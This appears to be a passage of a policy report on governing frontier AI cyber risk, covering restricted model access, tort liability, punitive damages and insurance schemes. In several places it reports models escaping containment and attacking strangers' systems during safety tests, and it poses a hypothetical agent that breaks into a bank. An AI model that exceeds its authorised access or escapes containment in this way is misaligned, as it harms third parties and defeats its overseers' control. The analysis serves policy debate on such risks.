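Developers already limit who can use the models that are best at hacking. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI restricted a cybersecurity version of ChatGPT to people who defend critical infrastructure (O'Brien, 2026, *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw*). In July, Google gave only governments and trusted partners access to a model that finds and repairs flaws.

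As with biology, the best argument for restricting models is that it gives defenders time. Those with early access would have four to seven months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a comparable model. AISI cautions that this gap can't be used to predict whether open models will match the large advances of spring 2026, so the period could be longer. Releasing a model to everyone at once may also favour attackers. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). For example, a hospital that lets an AI agent alter its live systems risks shutting them down, which criminals don't have to worry about.

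One argument for wider access is that few of the organisations that most need help are likely to qualify as trusted partners. Large technology companies already have some of the best security in the world, whereas the organisations most at risk from the attacks the NCSC described are those that neglect the basics. Google published no selection criteria when it announced its restricted model, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Defenders without access will also turn to other models if they have to. Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own computers to respond to the July breach, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

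Staged access is a reasonable compromise if it has an end date. A developer could first give a new model to the maintainers of widely used software and to operators of essential services, under published criteria and with a deadline for decisions. It could then give access to other verified defenders, and relax the limits further once open-weight models are as capable.

### What the breaches imply about probability

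Models have attacked strangers during safety tests by four developers and a government institute. Before July 2026, it was easy to dismiss this possibility as improbable. *Cybersecurity awareness will continue until it improves* (todb, 2026), a blog post for the security company runZero, describes the PHP flaws as part of "a wave of black swan cyber events". Black swans are events that almost nobody expected, so several in one month suggest that people's expectations were wrong.

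We can learn much less from the breaches about the chance of catastrophe. In its first search, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but those models had been told to hack something and had no cyber safeguards, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. None of the known damage came close to 50 serious injuries or $1 billion. If we count four incidents at Anthropic and one each at OpenAI, Meta, Google and AISI, there have been eight breaches and no catastrophes. Even if the eight were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the chance that a breach causes a catastrophe would run from zero to 31%.

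A regulator can still calculate how high that chance would have to be for a rule to pay for itself. Suppose there are eight breaches a year and a catastrophic one would cost $10 billion. A $500 million rule that prevented a fifth of the breaches would break even if one breach in 32 became a catastrophe, a rate that is hard to believe on present evidence. A $20 million rule that required isolated test environments and prevented half of the breaches would break even at one in 2,000. These costs and effects are invented, but they illustrate why a lawmaker who doubts that any test breach will end in disaster might still support the cheaper rule.

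## Why liability alone may not deter a catastrophe

Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation, which gives companies a reason to be careful. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm its models caused would want to prevent it, and no regulator would have to decide how good its filters must be. In a catastrophe, this deterrent depends on whether victims could win in court and the developer could pay them.

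### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a debt-collection company tells an AI agent built on Tarn's model to recover overdue payments, and gives it access to the company's computers. The agent breaks into a bank and takes money from thousands of accounts. The bank and its customers sue Tarn.

The victims could sue Tarn for negligence, arguing that it failed to take reasonable care. Everyone owes this duty to the people they foreseeably put at risk, so the victims need no contract with Tarn. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, think a developer could plausibly be liable in a case much like this one. They reach the same conclusion about a computer worm that escapes during testing and about an attack by a criminal whom better safeguards would have stopped.

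Courts usually treat a company's failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, but following common practice is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case, also decided by Judge Hand, about a tugboat without a working radio. Few tugs had one, but the court found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, Tarn could be negligent for using a weak filter even if every other developer used one.

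Victims face a difficulty because Tarn has most of the evidence about how it trained and tested its model. A court can order Tarn to hand over documents, but only if they exist. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of lawsuits could discourage developers from investigating or recording dangers. Legislators could counter this by requiring such records, or by having courts treat them as evidence of care.

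The victims could also bring a product liability claim, which in some states requires less proof of carelessness, arguing that the model was defectively designed or that Tarn failed to warn of its dangers. But courts have usually held that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object. That may be changing. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would remove the doubt by applying product liability law to AI systems, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* explains.

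The third possibility is strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity, such as storing explosives in a town. The victims would then not have to prove carelessness or a defect. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how large the danger is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much society gains from it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add to the list of such activities. Courts also tend not to apply the rule to dangerous objects that have left the defendant's control. That could favour the developer of an open-weight model over Tarn, which still runs its own model.

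### Criminals and customers

Tarn may escape liability if someone else's act came between its carelessness and the harm. Courts generally excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. Frontier developers would struggle to call misuse unforeseeable, because they publish reports on how criminals might misuse their models. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims about foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society. Courts in different states could similarly disagree about AI. Kierans and colleagues prefer the approach used for nuclear power, where an operator with inadequate security remains liable for harm that intruders cause.

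Victims must also show that the model contributed to their injury. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. After an AI-assisted epidemic, lawyers would have to argue before a jury about how much the model had helped. The developer could cite the Active Site trial, in which beginners with AI were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than those without it.

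In the debt-collection case, Tarn could blame its customer for giving the agent too much access, and the customer could reply that it had no way to inspect the model. Few precedents exist for dividing the blame, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Under the AI LEAD Act, a business that had misused or modified a model could be liable, but it could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Dismissing the claim makes sense when the fault lies in the model, since only the developer can fix it.

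Criminal law has a different gap, because the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that if an agent did something for which a person could be prosecuted, it is possible that "no one could be liable" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That could happen if the developer and the user had both taken reasonable care. If either was careless, negligence law might be enough. Another law professor, Paul Ohm, told a Senate hearing that the common law is flexible enough to cover new technology, though he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*).

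Two proposals from October 2026 would help victims. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

### The judgment-proof problem

Even if victims win in court, the developer may be judgment-proof, or unable to pay everything it owes. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this weakens the incentive to be careful. One of his examples is an electricity company with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. Because the company can lose only $100 million, it may build a plant that is not worth the risk and then spend too little on safety.

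An AI catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion and had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year would have an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A developer that could pay only $50 billion would face an expected cost of $50 million a year, or 5% of that loss. A safeguard that halved the chance would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $25 million a year to the developer.

In Shavell's model, x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral company with assets y smaller than L will instead minimise x + p(x)y, as though the accident could do only y worth of damage.

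Suppose each layer of safeguards costs the developer $40 million a year and halves the remaining chance of disaster. The first layer reduces the expected loss by $500 million, the second by $250 million, the third by $125 million and the fourth by $62.5 million. A fifth would reduce it by only $31 million, so four layers are best. The table shows how many layers the developer would buy, depending on how much it could pay. It assumes that courts would consider four layers reasonable care.

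| Most the developer could pay | Layers under strict liability | Layers under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $200 billion | 2 | 2 |
| $400 billion | 3 | 4 |
| $1 trillion | 4 | 4 |

Strict liability and negligence differ in the third row. With three layers, a developer that could pay $400 billion faces expected damages of $50 million a year. Under strict liability, a fourth layer would save it $25 million a year, which is less than the layer costs. Under negligence, the fourth layer would free it from liability and save it the full $50 million.

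Shavell found more generally that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later analysis, finds the reverse when care costs money rather than effort. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on safeguards anyway, so safeguards are slightly cheaper under strict liability. At a 1-in-1,000 chance of bankruptcy, the discount is only about 0.1%, too small to change the table. A bigger problem for negligence is that courts must be able to tell whether a developer has four layers or three.

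Neither rule gives the developer with $50 billion a reason to buy any safeguards. The developer also has little reason to insure against the full $1 trillion, because 95% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. This is one argument for making insurance compulsory.

### Would a trillion-dollar valuation help?

The stock market values some frontier developers at more than $1 trillion, but that doesn't necessarily put them in the last row of the table. A company's market value depends on the profits investors expect, and they would expect much less after a disaster. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion causes a $1 trillion loss, and its shares fall by 80% as customers leave and governments restrict its models. Selling the whole company would then raise about $300 billion, or 30 cents for each dollar the victims had lost.

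The developer would still have a strong reason to prevent the disaster, because its shareholders would lose money whether or not any of it reached the victims. If the disaster wiped out the developer's entire $1.5 trillion value, a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of it would cost shareholders an expected $1.5 billion a year, more than the victims' expected loss of $1 billion. For a developer this valuable, the judgment-proof problem may therefore be mainly one of compensating victims rather than deterring the developer, at least for losses of around $1 trillion.

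A high valuation provides less deterrence against larger disasters. In the earlier example of a million deaths, shareholders could lose only about 12% of the $13 trillion loss. Developers with little value to protect lack this deterrent. A failing company might release a risky model as its last chance of survival, and a rich parent company might put its AI business in a subsidiary with few assets. Finally, investors might sell the shares of every AI company after a disaster, including those of careful developers. A developer that expects to lose value because of its rivals' mistakes has less to gain from avoiding its own.

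### Harms beyond any court's reach

After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. A war or the collapse of a government could also close the courts. A smaller disaster could still exceed what the company could pay, and its exact size would then stop mattering to the company financially. Weil makes this point in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, using the example of a system that kills a million people. If courts awarded $13 million for each death, a developer with $50 billion would run out of money after about 3,800 deaths and pay nothing for the rest.

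In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate, a danger he calls "uninsurable risk". To make developers take account of it, he proposes that courts award punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, in smaller cases where the same kind of failure hurt someone. Developers would then pay for the uninsurable risk before a disaster, while they still had money. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes the goal as making developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

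In the $1 trillion example, a developer with $50 billion would leave $950 billion unpaid. If the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the unpaid part of the expected loss is $950 million a year. Suppose the same weakness in the model also causes a smaller, compensable incident once every 20 years on average. If a court added $19 billion in punitive damages each time, the developer would expect to pay another $950 million a year, and safeguards against the weakness would be worth as much to the developer as to society.

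### Objections to punitive damages

The proposal works only if smaller incidents happen often enough. If they happened once a century, the punitive damages would have to be $95 billion, which this developer could not pay. An award stays within its $50 billion only if the incidents happen at least once every 53 years or so. For the $13 trillion disaster, they must happen about once every four years. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce smaller incidents as warnings.

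The breaches of 2026 suggest that models that attack computers without permission may cause smaller incidents fairly often. With biological weapons, however, a would-be attacker who fails in the laboratory may injure nobody, so there would be no victim to bring a lawsuit in which a court could award punitive damages.

Developers could also respond by preventing the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, Tarn could stop its agents from entering banks but leave them able to attack power grids. Weil proposes basing punitive damages on how much the best precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large risk. A developer would then owe little extra for a failure unrelated to catastrophe. This is the right principle, but applying it would require detailed evidence about what each precaution does.

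Courts would also have to estimate the probability of the catastrophe. Forecasters' estimates of the risk of a human-caused epidemic varied at least 200-fold. If experts disagreed as widely about the $1 trillion disaster, their estimates could justify awards as different as $950 million and $190 billion. Weil hopes that technical researchers can lay the groundwork for better estimates. But people who have studied the question for years still disagree, and a jury would have only a few weeks to consider it.

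Existing law is another obstacle. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the victims' losses were $20 million, a $19 billion award would be 950 times as large. The court also ruled in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Weil's purpose is to price a risk rather than to punish, but a developer would certainly appeal. Legislators could change the rules on recklessness, but they could not override the two rulings, which interpret the Constitution.

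Weil's framework combines punitive damages with strict liability and a duty to carry more insurance as models become more dangerous, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

### The Trump administration's position

In the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration presented liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that "the best way to guarantee safety" is to make creators liable for what they build. He also rejected a government "liability shield" for AI companies and held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face breach, as Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not say what would happen if they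 failed to do so.

In November, the task force advised federal agencies to limit "regulatory liability" for the next 12 months and possibly longer, because companies that feared penalties might hide what had gone wrong (Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). The advice concerned action by agencies, so it would not by itself stop victims from suing.

A good reason for this change is that an early report by one company can help others find their own breaches, as happened in 2026. However, the policy would be safer if agencies offered leniency only to companies that reported promptly and fixed the problem. Without new rules, the administration must rely mostly on the fear of penalties and lawsuits, and a general exemption would weaken that fear for careless companies too.

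### Strict liability or a shield

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks, wants much stronger liability. Its model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for an event that killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. Harm over any 12-month period would be added together, so a long series of attacks could qualify.

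The bill would remove several obstacles for victims in court. They would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. Businesses that only used the model would be exempt, and contracts that made them cover the developer's costs would be void. If several developers contributed to the model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. Someone who released a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions.

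Strict liability would not, however, increase the amount a developer could pay. In the $1 trillion example, a developer with $50 billion would still face only 5% of the expected loss. The bill's new rule would also apply only to the disasters that developers are least able to pay for. Weil's approach instead relies on smaller cases to deter developers, because a court could collect the damages.

Illinois SB 3444, by contrast, would have shielded developers from liability if they published and followed a safety protocol, unless they caused harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The protocol needed to contain only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and safeguards. Under the text in the Illinois General Assembly's records, a developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's requirements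 or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

A shield of this kind gives developers a reason to accept outside testing and spares a careful company from ruin after an unforeseeable accident. But the bill set no minimum standard for the safeguards. Suppose Tarn publishes a protocol that calls for filtering out 97% of dangerous requests, then learns that a 99% filter costs little. The threat of negligence claims would normally push it to upgrade. Under SB 3444, Tarn could keep the old filter without risking a negligence claim for a critical harm, though a court might eventually consider the delay reckless. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even conditional shields can discourage companies from doing more than the rules require.

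### Should regulation come first?

Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that if lawmakers had to choose between regulation and tort law for frontier AI, they should probably choose regulation. One reason is the judgment-proof problem, which judges may worsen by limiting damages that seem unfairly large. Another is that courts would be slow to establish what reasonable care means for a technology that changes every few months, because lawsuits can take years to reach judgment and most settle before then.

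Liability also depends on each developer's estimate of the danger. Suppose two developers each have $50 billion and face the same 1-in-1,000 annual risk of causing a catastrophe, but one believes its risk is 1 in 100,000. That developer would expect to pay $500,000 a year instead of $50 million, and would probably release its model sooner. The companies that move fastest may therefore be those that most underestimate the danger. A regulation that requires specific precautions also binds overconfident companies.

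Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that liability has other advantages. Regulators often know less than the companies they oversee, their rules can become outdated, and companies may find it harder to influence courts in fifty states than a single agency. But strict liability could go too far if it discouraged developers from releasing models whose public benefits outweighed the harm.

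The two approaches can also support each other, since a court deciding whether Tarn was careless can ask whether it met the regulator's standard. Weil's case for relying mainly on liability is strong for ordinary harms, such as the thefts from the bank, because the developer can pay and victims can identify their losses. The case for regulation is stronger for catastrophes, because a regulator can penalise Tarn for a weak filter even in a year when nobody is hurt, whereas victims can sue only after they are harmed.

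## Insurance, bonds and shared funds

A financial-responsibility rule could ease the judgment-proof problem, because the money for victims can come from someone other than the developer or from an account the developer cannot draw on. The rule still depends on liability law, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If no court would hold the developer responsible, the insurer pays nothing. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group whose draft report had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause.

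### Who would pay for a $100 billion loss

Suppose Tarn's model contributes to a cyberattack that does $100 billion in damage, and a court orders Tarn to pay for all of it. Tarn can raise only $20 billion by selling everything it owns, so the victims lose the other $80 billion.

If the law had made Tarn buy a $2 billion insurance policy, the insurer would have added $2 billion to the money available for victims, leaving them with $78 billion in uncompensated losses. A surety bond would probably have added less. Under a bond, a surety company promises to pay victims up to $2 billion if Tarn does not. Tarn must then repay the surety, which may ask for collateral in advance. If Tarn had pledged $2 billion of its assets, the surety's payment would in effect have come out of Tarn's own $20 billion. A $2 billion reserve in a locked account would have had the same result. Bonds and reserves stop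 a struggling company from spending the money before victims are paid, but they do not increase the company's assets.

A mutual is an insurance company that its customers own. If Tarn and four rivals had set one up with enough money to pay $5 billion for a single disaster, the victims would lose $75 billion. The members would fund the $5 billion through their past contributions and higher ones afterwards.

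*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer fails and cannot pay for all the harm it caused, the other developers pay the rest. State guaranty funds already do something similar when an American insurer becomes insolvent. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. If the four rivals had to cover $80 billion and their shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they would pay $32 billion, $24 billion, $16 billion and $8 billion, and the victims would recover everything. But a disaster this large could reduce the value of every AI company just when the rivals needed to raise the money.

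Investors in a catastrophe bond put money into a separate fund in return for a yearly payment from the developer. If a defined disaster happens, the fund pays out and the investors lose some or all of their money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates that developers would pay 10% to 14% of the fund each year. Five developers paying $10 million each could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million, which might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Defining the disaster is the main difficulty. Waiting for a court to award damages is slow. A measurable trigger, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of resources, would release the money faster but might miss a real catastrophe.

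The table shows who pays in each case, in billions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Tarn | Others | Left with victims or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| $2 billion insurance policy | 20 | 2 (insurer) | 78 |
| $2 billion surety bond with full collateral | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| $2 billion reserve | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Mutual that can pay $5 billion | 20 | 5 (mutual) | 75 |
| Shared residual liability | 20 | 80 (other developers) | 0 |
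| $500 million catastrophe bond | 20 | 0.5 (investors) | 79.5 |

Only shared liability raises money on the scale of the loss. For a disaster this large, the value of the other arrangements depends mostly on whether they make it less likely.

### The insurance market in 2026

Larger policies would change the table, but insurers are not offering them. Most American businesses bought their current policies before insurers had thought much about generative AI, so those policies generally cover it. That coverage may soon end, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damage. More than 60 property and casualty insurers have filed for such exclusions this year.

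A few specialists are offering AI cover instead. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated. But specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Frontier developers have somewhat more. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance, which would cover 0.3% of a $100 billion loss. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement out of its own funds.

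Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked people in the industry what a frontier developer would pay for insurance against catastrophes. A few insurers might sell a policy of up to a few hundred million dollars for 6% to 10% of that amount each year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. Trout expects that nobody would sell a policy for much more than $500 million.

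Insurers have good reasons for this reluctance. CSIS cites an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, which found that generative AI fails three of the nine usual tests of whether a risk is insurable. The largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and insurers cannot see how their customers use AI. Claims could also arrive together. If thousands of businesses rely on one model and it fails, an insurer cannot rely on premiums from unaffected customers to pay the claims.

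A law that immediately required $2 billion of cover might therefore amount to a ban on frontier models. Congress faced this problem with nuclear power and space launches.

### Nuclear power

In the 1950s American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 ended the deadlock. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes liability under the act as strict (victims do not have to prove carelessness), exclusive (only the plant's operator is liable) and limited (the law caps the total). Insurers provided the cover by pooling their money in a joint company, American Nuclear Insurers.

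Each nuclear plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors owe up to $158 million per reactor, whoever caused it. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the insurance and the operators' payments together provide about $15.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A 5% surcharge on the operators' payments can raise the total to about $16.3 billion.

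After a $100 billion nuclear accident, the insurer would pay $500 million and the reactors' owners about $15.8 billion. Nobody has promised to pay the remaining $83.7 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fact sheet *Nuclear Insurance* says only that Congress is committed to deciding whether more relief is necessary.

Frontier AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. Brookings counted five to eight under SB 53. If they had to raise $15 billion between them, each would owe about $1.9 billion to $3 billion. The richest could pay that, but Tarn would lose roughly a year's revenue or more because of a rival's mistake.

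Lawmakers should be slower to copy the act's liability cap than any other part of it. Trout defends a cap for AI because bankruptcy limits what a company can pay anyway and because premiums would be prohibitive without one. Trout also argues that a cap far above $200 billion would mostly make developers do less, without making them more careful. But the nuclear cap is much lower, at about $16 billion for the whole industry. A developer that could raise $300 billion after a disaster, like the one in the earlier example, could pay for a $100 billion loss by itself, but under a cap that low the public could be left with most of it. Nor is a cap needed to keep premiums down, because the policy limit already restricts what an insurer can lose. The law could require a $2 billion policy and still leave the developer liable for everything above it.

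### Space launches and the 1-in-10-million cut-off

The rules for space launches specify how improbable a loss must be before insurance does not have to cover it. Under *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bases the required insurance for each launch on the "maximum probable loss". For harm to third parties, this is the largest loss with a probability of at least 1 in 10 million. The FAA's *Financial Responsibility* warns that the maximum probable loss is not the largest possible loss.

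Suppose a rocket has a 1-in-1-million chance of destroying a $50 million warehouse and a 1-in-50-million chance of hitting a full stadium and causing $20 billion in losses. The FAA would ignore the stadium, so the company would need no more than $50 million of cover. Yet the expected loss per launch is $400 from the stadium and only $50 from the warehouse.

The cut-off therefore conflicts with the principle that a harm should be weighted by both its size and its probability. The conflict hardly matters for rockets, where the amount involved is only $400, but it could matter more for AI. If the chance of the $13 trillion disaster in the earlier example were just under 1 in 10 million a year, the cut-off would exclude an expected loss of about $1.3 million a year. At the same probability, the death of all eight billion people alive today, valued at about $100 quadrillion, is an expected loss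 of about $10 billion a year. No insurer could compensate anyone for such a disaster, so a cut-off is sensible for setting insurance requirements, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to require better safeguards.

Most published estimates of AI risk are well above the cut-off in the launch rules, so those rules are not a reason to dismiss the risk. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI, one of the lower figures, is about 1 in 20,000 a year. But the result depends on the unit, and the FAA assesses one launch at a time. If Tarn's model had a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and handled 100 million exchanges a day, the chance per exchange would be about 1 in 36 trillion, far below the cut-off. A law that borrowed the cut-off would have to apply it to a year's operations or to a whole model.

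The launch rules exclude catastrophes mainly through a separate ceiling on required insurance. The FAA never requires more than $500 million of insurance for third-party claims, or more than companies can buy at a reasonable cost. Above the required amount, the government may pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $4 billion today, if Congress provides the money (eCFR). SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that the year's defence bill extended this arrangement through September 2028. These two layers would leave more than $95 billion of a $100 billion loss uncovered.

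An AI law could usefully copy two smaller provisions. A launch company may use something other than insurance to show that it can pay, if the method is equally reliable. And an insurer must pay victims even if its customer has gone bankrupt or broken the terms of the policy. Without the second provision, an insurer could refuse to pay Tarn's victims because Tarn had switched off a filter.

### Would insurers make developers safer?

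An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them, but its customer has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. If Tarn has a $2 billion policy, it pays nothing when it causes a $1 billion loss, even though it could easily have covered that loss itself. A deductible, which makes Tarn pay the first part of any loss, would restore some of its incentive to be careful.

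Whether the insurer's influence outweighs moral hazard depends largely on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the $100 billion cyberattack has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, and a safeguard costing $40 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth $50 million a year to society but only $10 million a year to Tarn, which can lose no more than $20 billion. Tarn therefore does not buy it.

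If an insurer knew the odds and charged Tarn only its expected payout, the premium for a $2 billion policy would be $2 million a year. The safeguard would reduce the premium by $1 million, still too little to persuade Tarn to buy it. At the 6% to 10% that insurers mentioned to Trout, the premium would be $120 million to $200 million, nearly all of it a charge for uncertainty. If the insurer halved this premium in return for the safeguard, Tarn would save at least $60 million and would buy the safeguard. But if the insurer based the premium on Tarn's revenue, the safeguard would save Tarn nothing.

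*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) found that cyber insurers have mostly done the last of these. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, so insurers knew little about how often attacks happened or what they cost. They assessed customers with long questionnaires, which often failed to show whether a company had set up its defences properly. Many insurers avoided closer inspection for fear of losing customers to less demanding competitors. Insurers therefore set most premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often got no discount.

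Cyber insurers also learned less from attacks than they could have. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use the information in court. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers tend to reduce their customers' liability instead of the danger when data is poor and nobody knows which safeguards work, and expect the same with AI.

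Trout takes a more favourable view of cyber insurance. The NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, yet that year they paid out only 32.4% of their cyber premiums in claims. Trout attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. These figures show that insurers can charge enough in total to stay in business, partly because their policies exclude the worst attacks. But they are not evidence that customers became safer, and Trout accepts that they reveal little about how insurers price individual companies. Schwarcz and Wolff make the stronger argument about whether cyber insurance improves safety.

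Trout's stronger evidence comes from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and charges more where it finds problems. A 1981 study calculated from its premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Researchers who reviewed the actual accidents in 1992 found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

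This is impressive because the insurers had hardly any past accidents to work from, and it weakens the objection that nobody can price a disaster without a record of losses. But estimating a danger well is different from reducing it, and the insurers' contribution to safety is hard to isolate because a powerful public regulator was inspecting the same plants. Reactors also change slowly enough that an engineer who understood one in 1975 still understood it in 1985, whereas an expert on the frontier models of 2024 would already be out of date.

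Insurers have done worst with dangers they had not thought of. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Insurers have thought about AI-assisted pandemics and cyberattacks, as they had about reactor accidents. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) renews the proposal in *Dark Speculation* that insurers price detailed AI scenarios, which might reveal some of the dangers they have missed.

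### A narrow, deep mandate

Trout argues that insurers generally do more to prevent losses when they have a few large policies instead of many small ones, and when they face little competition. Trout therefore proposes requiring only a few leading developers to insure against specified catastrophes, each with about $2 billion of cover or more. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. They would also need a high financial-strength rating, to discourage them from charging too little.

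Trout expects that a broad, shallow mandate, which might require $100 million of cover from thousands of businesses, would lead insurers to sell policies cheaply and wait to see what goes wrong. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on a single customer has good reason to send in its own experts.

Trout would also bar developers from using a pure captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Microsoft already have captives. If a captive counted, either company could meet the requirement by moving money between parts of its business, and no outsider would examine its models.

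Since no ordinary insurer would sell such a large policy, Trout would have the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If developers refused, the government would make insurers form a joint company like the one nuclear insurers created. Either body would probably have no competitors, so a developer that disliked its inspections could not switch insurers, which answers one of Schwarcz and Wolff's main complaints.

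A single insurer would still lack good evidence about which safeguards work, and after a cyberattack it might never learn that the attacker had used AI. Trout acknowledges that insurers find it harder to prevent deliberate misuse than accidents, and most of the biological dangers and many of the cyber dangers involve deliberate misuse. Insurers would be better placed to prevent breaches like those during developers' tests, because an inspector could have checked for an open internet connection.

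Insurance can also fail when harm is delayed. Asbestos insurers faced enormous claims decades after workers had breathed in the dust. Similarly, a thief might steal Tarn's model this year and use it in an attack five years from now. A policy that covers only claims made while it is in force would pay nothing if Tarn had closed by then. The law should therefore require the policy in force at the time of the theft to pay, although insurers would charge more for such open-ended cover.

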